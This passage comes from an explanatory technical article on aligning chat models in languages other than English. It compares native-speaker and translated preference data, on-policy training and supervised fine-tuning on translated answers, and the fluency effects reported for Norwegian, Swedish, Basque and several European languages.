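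MENLO's prompts also started in English, as templates with gaps for the country, nationality or holiday. Professional translators from each region adapted them, and models then answered directly in the target language. MENLO therefore contains native speakers' preferences on translated prompts, but none on machine-translated answers.

The team trained a small judge on the ratings and used it as the reward model for a chat model, Qwen3-4B, which learned from its own answers to 3,000 prompts. Raters and a second LLM judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese.

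| Evaluator | Score before | Score after | Trained model better | Trained model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 69.7% | 9.6% |
| Human raters | 3.31 | 3.67 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

The human raters also preferred the trained model, but their scores showed a gain of 0.36 points, compared with 0.86 for the judge's. They rated the trained model's answer as worse in more than a third of comparisons, compared with a tenth for the judge. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that LLM judges favour an exaggerated native style. The judge in the table was also trained on MENLO's ratings, so it may have shared some errors with the reward model. A policy trained to score well on the reward model would then tend to score well with the judge too.

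Still, this is better evidence that native speakers' preferences can improve a chat model than a test scored only by machines. It doesn't show that they work better than translated ones, because the main comparison doesn't include a policy trained with a judge that learned from translated pairs, or with the same judge before it was trained on MENLO's labels. But the labels seem to contain something that English data lacks. When the team trained a judge only on the English part of MENLO, its performance across the 47 varieties fell below the baseline. In contrast, the English reward models of Hong and colleagues transferred well to translated tests of general quality.

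GPT-4o's scores for individual answers on CARE had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' scores, but a judge that can tell very good answers from very bad ones may still misjudge a small change after training. CARE's scoring instructions for questions about places and opinions also cover accuracy, depth and relevance, so a model could score well by giving the right facts in stiff Chinese.

In a language with little data, LLM judges can even rank models in the opposite order from native speakers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares LLM judges with three native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. For language quality, the speakers gave a version of YandexGPT 3.82 out of 5 and a version of the much older GPT-2 only 2.33. The LLM judges put GPT-2 slightly ahead, by 2.66 to 2.56. The speakers rated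 only 11 of YandexGPT's answers, but the gap between the models was large. If translated preferences made a model's Bashkir less natural, judges like these could easily miss it.

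## Can a model be aligned without training on translated answers?

A model can be aligned without training on translated answers, at least in a language it already writes well. In an experiment on Norwegian, native speakers found a chat model more fluent when it had trained on its own answers than when it had trained to imitate translated ones. The judge that scored the chat model's own answers wrote poor Norwegian, but this did no visible harm.

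### One Norwegian model, trained two ways

Samuel and colleagues began with NorMistral 11B, a version of the open model Mistral Nemo with extra training on Norwegian text. They used a short round of SFT on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the chat format, then made two chat models from the result.

The first model was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a Norwegian translation of No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 English prompts with human-written answers. Tower-Plus, a translation model with 72 billion parameters, translated both the prompts and the answers.

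The second used on-policy training and needed only the translated prompts. NorMistral wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge scored every answer from 1 to 10. The judge could consult the original English answer, so the English data still guided the training, but NorMistral never trained on a translated answer. Each update depended on how an answer's score r compared with the other scores for the same prompt:

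A = ( r − mean of the eight scores ) / ( standard deviation of the eight scores )

If the scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scores 8 gets A = 2 and becomes more likely. An answer that scores 5 gets A = −1 and becomes less likely.

The judge was the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, which shares NorMistral's origins but lacks its extra Norwegian training. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, but not whether the Norwegian sounded natural. They capped English answers to Norwegian prompts at 2 points.

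Five native speakers then compared three models' answers to 100 prompts that Norwegians had written, two answers at a time, making 300 pairs. They had to judge only the language, not accuracy or completeness. The table shows how often each model won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Model | Against translated SFT | Against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT | – | 87.5% |

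About a third of the comparisons between the two NorMistral models were ties, so the on-policy model won roughly 51% outright and lost 16%. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the 67.5% is about 7 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be chance.

Both models usually wrote good Norwegian, and the difference came mostly from occasional translationese in the SFT model's answers. For example, an SFT checkpoint wrote that the Eurovision Song Contest takes place *på en natt i mai*, a literal translation of "on a night in May", where Norwegian would leave out *på*.

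We can't tell from these verdicts which model was more helpful, or separate the effect of translation from the effect of imitating someone else's text. To separate these effects, the team would have needed a third model, trained by SFT on answers that Norwegians had written. No suitable dataset existed, which was the reason for the project.

### A scorer trained to dislike translationese

Each annotator spent 15 to 20 hours on the 300 pairs, so Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency scorer for their other experiments. It is a reward model trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on two kinds of pairs. In the first, the rejected text is a sentence by a learner of Norwegian and the preferred text is a corrected version. In the second, the preferred text is an ordinary Norwegian sentence and the rejected text is its back-translation. The second kind deliberately trains the scorer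 to distinguish original from translated text, which a general reward model might learn to do by accident.

When the annotators had agreed on a winner, the scorer picked the same answer 85.5% of the time, and individual annotators did so 83.2% of the time. However, two thirds of the pairs included an answer from Mistral Nemo, which nearly always lost. By a rough calculation, a rule that ranked the three models and ignored the text would have matched the annotators on at least 86% of the pairs with a winner. The scorer is therefore more trustworthy for averages over many answers than for any single answer.

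The reward model gave the on-policy model an average of 92.2% and the SFT model 85.7%. These percentages are rescaled from raw scores of 2.47 and 1.94, which makes the gap look small. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.53 difference in raw scores gives the on-policy answer a 63% chance of winning, close to the annotators' 67.5%.

### Changing the judge and the translator

The team used the scorer to test whether a more fluent judge makes a more fluent policy. They repeated the on-policy training with eight judges and measured how well each judge answered questions about Norwegian texts.

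| Judge | Reading comprehension | Judge's fluency | Policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |

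The correlation between the judge's fluency and the policy's was only 0.067. Eight judges are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the ranges are better evidence. The judges' fluency varied by 45 points, while the policies' varied by 2. Qwen 2.5 14B, whose own Norwegian scored 39.0, trained a policy that scored 93.1. All eight judges read Norwegian well, so the experiment can't show what happens with a judge that barely understands the language.

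Exposure to translated answers had a larger effect than the choice of judge. In one test, the team translated the 1,000 English conversations from the first stage into Norwegian and left the on-policy stage unchanged. Final fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0. Repeating the English conversations also lowered it, to 93.2 with two passes and 92.8 with four, so SFT on any outside text may cause part of the drop. The team doesn't report repeated runs, and a one-point difference could be noise.

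Better translators did less harm. The team made five Norwegian versions of No Robots and ran SFT on each one.

| Translator | Parameters | Fluency after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4 |
| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2 |

The score for OPUS may slightly understate fluency, because the back-translations that the scorer was trained to reject came from systems in the same OPUS collection. Even with the best translator, SFT produced a less fluent model than any of the on-policy runs did.

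Longer on-policy training did not reduce fluency. The score started at 87.5% because the model still answered some prompts in English, rose during the first 50 steps as it switched to Norwegian, and then stayed at around 93%.

### Why on-policy training preserves fluency

SFT most strongly affects wording that the policy was unlikely to produce. The loss on a word is −log of the policy's probability for it, which is 0.7 for a word with a 50% chance and 6.9 for a word with a 0.1% chance. A fluent Norwegian model assigns a low probability to stiff, English-sounding phrases, so SFT on translated answers that contain them strongly increases their probability.

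On-policy training can reinforce a phrase only if the policy generates it. In the Norwegian experiment, each step used 1,024 answers, eight for each of 128 prompts. A phrase that occurs in one answer in 100,000 would appear about once every hundred steps. Even then, it would become more likely only if the answer containing it scored above average.

The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, the one behind DPO, makes the same point. For two wordings a and b of the same answer, it gives:

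π(a) / π(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] × e^( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If the judge scores both wordings equally, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A model that was nine times as likely to choose the natural wording before training will still be nine times as likely afterwards. The judge only has to recognise better content, because its own Norwegian never becomes training text. The formula also explains why a translated first stage does lasting damage, because on-policy training preserves the odds it starts with, even when they favour the unnatural wording.

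This protection depends on the judge not favouring translationese. The drift penalty in the Norwegian experiment was weak, with β = 0.01. If a judge scored the stiff wording 0.05 points higher, the formula would multiply the odds of that wording by e^5, about 150. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and the team rescaled the scores, so the number describes an extreme case. But the language models that Kunz and colleagues tested tended to favour machine-translated Swedish, so developers can't assume the judge is neutral.

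*Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes the difference between the methods using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

In SFT, p is the distribution of the training answers and q is the policy. The sum is large when the data contains answers that the policy rarely writes, so the policy has to spread its probability over everything in the data, including the translationese. In on-policy training, p is the policy and q is the ideal policy. The policy is penalized for writing answers that the ideal policy would avoid, but it doesn't have to cover every kind of good answer and can keep to the ones it already writes.

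*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found evidence of this beyond Norwegian, comparing on-policy training with SFT on language models and robotics models. When both had learned a new task about equally well, the on-policy models had kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved it from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. On-policy training also lowers the probability of poor answers, which SFT never does, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the resistance to forgetting to training on the model's own samples.

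Samuel and colleagues did not test DPO on translated pairs, and its effect on fluency is harder to predict. Like SFT, it trains on text the policy did not generate, but its effects on phrasing that both answers share may largely cancel, so it could harm fluency less than the Norwegian SFT did. Many developers use both methods. The Dicta-LM models had learned to chat from largely translated conversations before DPO began, and LIDR added an SFT term on translated answers to its DPO loss. The Norwegian result is a direct reason to worry that those parts of their training harmed fluency.

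### Swedish lost its idioms, but Basque did not get worse

Translated SFT also weakened models' preference for natural wording in Swedish. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) tested which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability per token. One set of pairs contrasted real idioms with plausible inventions, such as the Swedish idiom of comparing "apples and pears" with a false version using "apples and oranges". Another contrasted translationese with natural Swedish, such as *Låt oss ta en titt*, a literal "let us take a look", with *Kom så kollar vi*, roughly "come on, let's check". The table shows how often each model preferred the better sentence before and after SFT on translated conversations. Chance is 50%.

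| Model | Grammar | Idioms | Natural wording over translationese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters, Swedish only | 90.0% → 86.4% | 63.2% → 48.5% | 58.2% → 50.0% |
| 135 million parameters, English then Swedish | 95.8% → 93.9% | 81.8% → 68.4% | 69.4% → 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with extra Scandinavian training | 98.6% → 98.2% | 94.1% → 88.9% | 82.1% → 59.7% |

The largest model's grammar hardly got worse, but its preference for natural wording fell by 22 points. That test had only 134 pairs for this model, so the drop is 30 pairs, which is still far more than chance would explain. In the two small models the preference disappeared completely, and most of the damage came early in training, so a developer couldn't avoid it just by using less data.

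The translations weren't obviously bad. For the small models, Kunz told the translator, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, to write as naturally as possible, and a check of 20 conversations found little translationese. Kunz's second explanation is that instruction data is formal and technical, while many idioms belong to speech. SFT on formal answers originally written in Swedish might have had some of the same effect, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

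The evidence from Basque suggests the opposite. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary Basque text mixed with example conversations in English, in Basque translation, or in both. About 1,680 Basque speakers then compared the models' answers on a public website, voting separately on content and language. The votes gave each model a score similar to a chess rating.

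| Training added to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Content | Language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 766 | 783 |
| Basque text and English conversations | 1031 | 1036 |
| Basque text and translated conversations | 1045 | 1034 |
| Basque text and both | 1047 | 1038 |

The three trained versions have nearly identical language scores, with margins of error of about 10 points. If the translated answers made the model's Basque less natural, voters didn't notice.

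One possible reason is that training mixed in about 3.5 billion tokens of original Basque. Kunz similarly suggests that repeating some of the original Swedish text during SFT might protect a model's Swedish idioms. Voters may also have been paying attention to more serious problems. Sainz and colleagues knew of no open model family that wrote correct Basque, and a slightly stiff phrase wouldn't stand out among frequent grammatical errors.

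The translated conversations weren't necessary either. A 70-billion-parameter version trained on Basque text and English conversations, with no translated answers in the added data, scored 1083 for language. This was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1082) and GPT-4o (1093), although both scored higher on content. Sainz and colleagues used SFT but no preference training, so their method shows how to build a fluent chat model as a starting point for preference training.

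### Polishing translated answers

Developers who can't avoid translated answers may be able to improve them before training on them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, asked expert translators to mark overly literal passages in translations by language models. In 43% of GPT-4's English-to-Chinese documents, such passages made up more than a fifth of the text. Telling GPT-4 in advance to write naturally lowered the share of such documents to 35%, while having it polish its own finished translation lowered it to 25%.

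The team traced the literal translations to supervised training. In a sample of the data used to train the ALMA translation models, 40% of the Chinese translations and 34% of the English ones were just as literal. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of this data, and the experts ranked the resulting translations from 1 (best) to 3.

| Training translations | English to Chinese | German to English |
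|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Newly translated by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Original, polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

New translations from GPT-4 helped much less than polished ones, so the gain didn't come simply from using a stronger model's text. Discarding the least natural fifth of the training translations also improved naturalness and quality. Naturalness was measured by the probability Llama assigned to the text, which correlated only weakly with the experts' judgments (0.34 for Chinese and 0.21 for English).

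Li and colleagues worked on translation rather than chat, but a developer could polish translated answers in the same way. Both answers in a preference pair would need polishing, because otherwise the difference in polish would become a cue, as translation does when only one answer is translated.

### DPO on the model's own answers

On-policy training takes a lot of compute because the policy, its reference copy and the judge all have to run during training. *CroCo* tested a method that needs less compute, in which the policy generates all its answers before training starts. The policy, EuroLLM-9B, generated 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in seven languages. A reward model then scored them. It was trained only on English preferences but built on the multilingual Qwen3 8B. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two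 standard deviations below the average, which was usually a poor but recognisable attempt at the task. DPO then trained the policy on these pairs.

A reward model like this needs to rank Danish answers correctly against each other, but its scores for Danish and French answers don't have to be comparable. Hong and colleagues' English-trained reward models had already transferred well to other languages. Here, average scores differed between languages by at most 0.9 points, while scores within a language typically varied by about 6.

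The table shows EuroLLM's scores on tests of knowledge, reading and grammar after training on all seven languages together. The middle column is for SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answers.

| Language | Before training | SFT on translated answers | SFT on own best answers | DPO on own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | −8.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| German | 47.4 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
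| English | 56.8 | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −4.8 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| French | 52.2 | −6.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −9.9 | +5.0 | −1.3 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −6.5 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

SFT on translated answers lowered EuroLLM's scores by 6.3 points on average, while SFT on its own best answers did not lower them. The training method was the same, so the source of the answers seems to explain the difference, as expected from the account of on-policy training.

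For the project's second model, the smaller aya-3B, however, SFT lowered scores by about the same amount whether the answers were translated (7.5 points on average) or the model's own (7.4), while DPO left scores almost unchanged. The SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs did, so each update could change the model much more. Some of DPO's apparent safety may come from that difference.

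In open-ended chat, DPO on EuroLLM's own answers gave modest gains. One LLM judge preferred the trained model to the original in 54–58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and a second judge did in 51–57%. For aya-3B, the first judge preferred the trained version in all seven languages, but the second slightly preferred the original in Danish and English. No native speakers read the answers, so these results don't show whether training changed how natural the models' Danish or Italian was.

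Two tests suggest that training on new answers from the policy itself mattered less here than in Norwegian. When EuroLLM trained on pairs written by aya-3B instead of its own, its average gain fell only from 0.4 points to 0.2. In Danish, a version that wrote new answers throughout training stayed within 0.2 points of the original model, while DPO on fixed pairs gained about 0.6. However, the version with new answers had only 16 per prompt to choose from instead of 64. Both tests also measured knowledge and language skills, where stiff phrasing in an answer has little effect on the score.

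The language of the prompt made a clearer difference. In the combined dataset, the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt could be in different languages. When the prompt was in the language of the chosen answer, the average score across the six languages other than Italian rose by 0.7 points. It fell by 1.3 points when the prompt language was picked at random, and by 2.2 when the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer. The last result makes sense because those pairs reward the policy for answering in the wrong language. Italian instead gained 7.3 points from the mismatched prompts, but the Italian average comes from very few tests and moved erratically throughout the project.

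### What these methods still need

All of these methods need a model that can already write the language. On-policy training can select among a model's answers, but if they are all in bad Hausa, the best one will be too. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), models trained with DPO learned to refuse harmful requests accurately, but Gemini rated the quality of 94–95% of their answers to such requests as low, about the same as before training. After SFT, 32% or 45% of answers were rated medium or high, depending on the version. If a model writes a language badly, training on text from outside the model may be the only way to improve its writing.

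That text doesn't have to be chat data. NorMistral became fluent from ordinary Norwegian writing, and in Basque, the original text mattered far more than the language of the conversations. A strong model can also write new training examples directly in the language, but then that model has to meet the same requirement. *Synthetic Instruction Generation for Low-Resource Nordic Languages* (2026) reports that in the largest Nordic languages, native speakers rated models trained on such examples as highly as models trained on human-written ones. Quality dropped sharply in Icelandic, in which the generating model was weaker.

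A judge that writes the language badly can still be useful if it understands what it reads. The eight Norwegian judges answered 86–92% of the reading questions correctly, and *CroCo*'s reward model picked the answer labelled as better in 88% of M-RewardBench's pairs. If a judge can't follow the language and scores answers roughly at random, its updates will mostly cancel out, so the policy may stay fluent but won't become more helpful. The language models that ranked GPT-2 above YandexGPT in Bashkir would be worse than random judges, because they could train a policy towards poorer language.

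Both Samuel and colleagues and *CroCo* translated their prompts from English, and Yang and colleagues' cross-lingual method uses English prompts alongside translated ones. All these policies were therefore trained on questions that English speakers thought to ask. Prompts from native speakers are much easier to collect than good answers. The Basque website ran for 14 days, offered prizes to active users, and gathered 12,890 votes on answers to prompts that Basque speakers had typed themselves.
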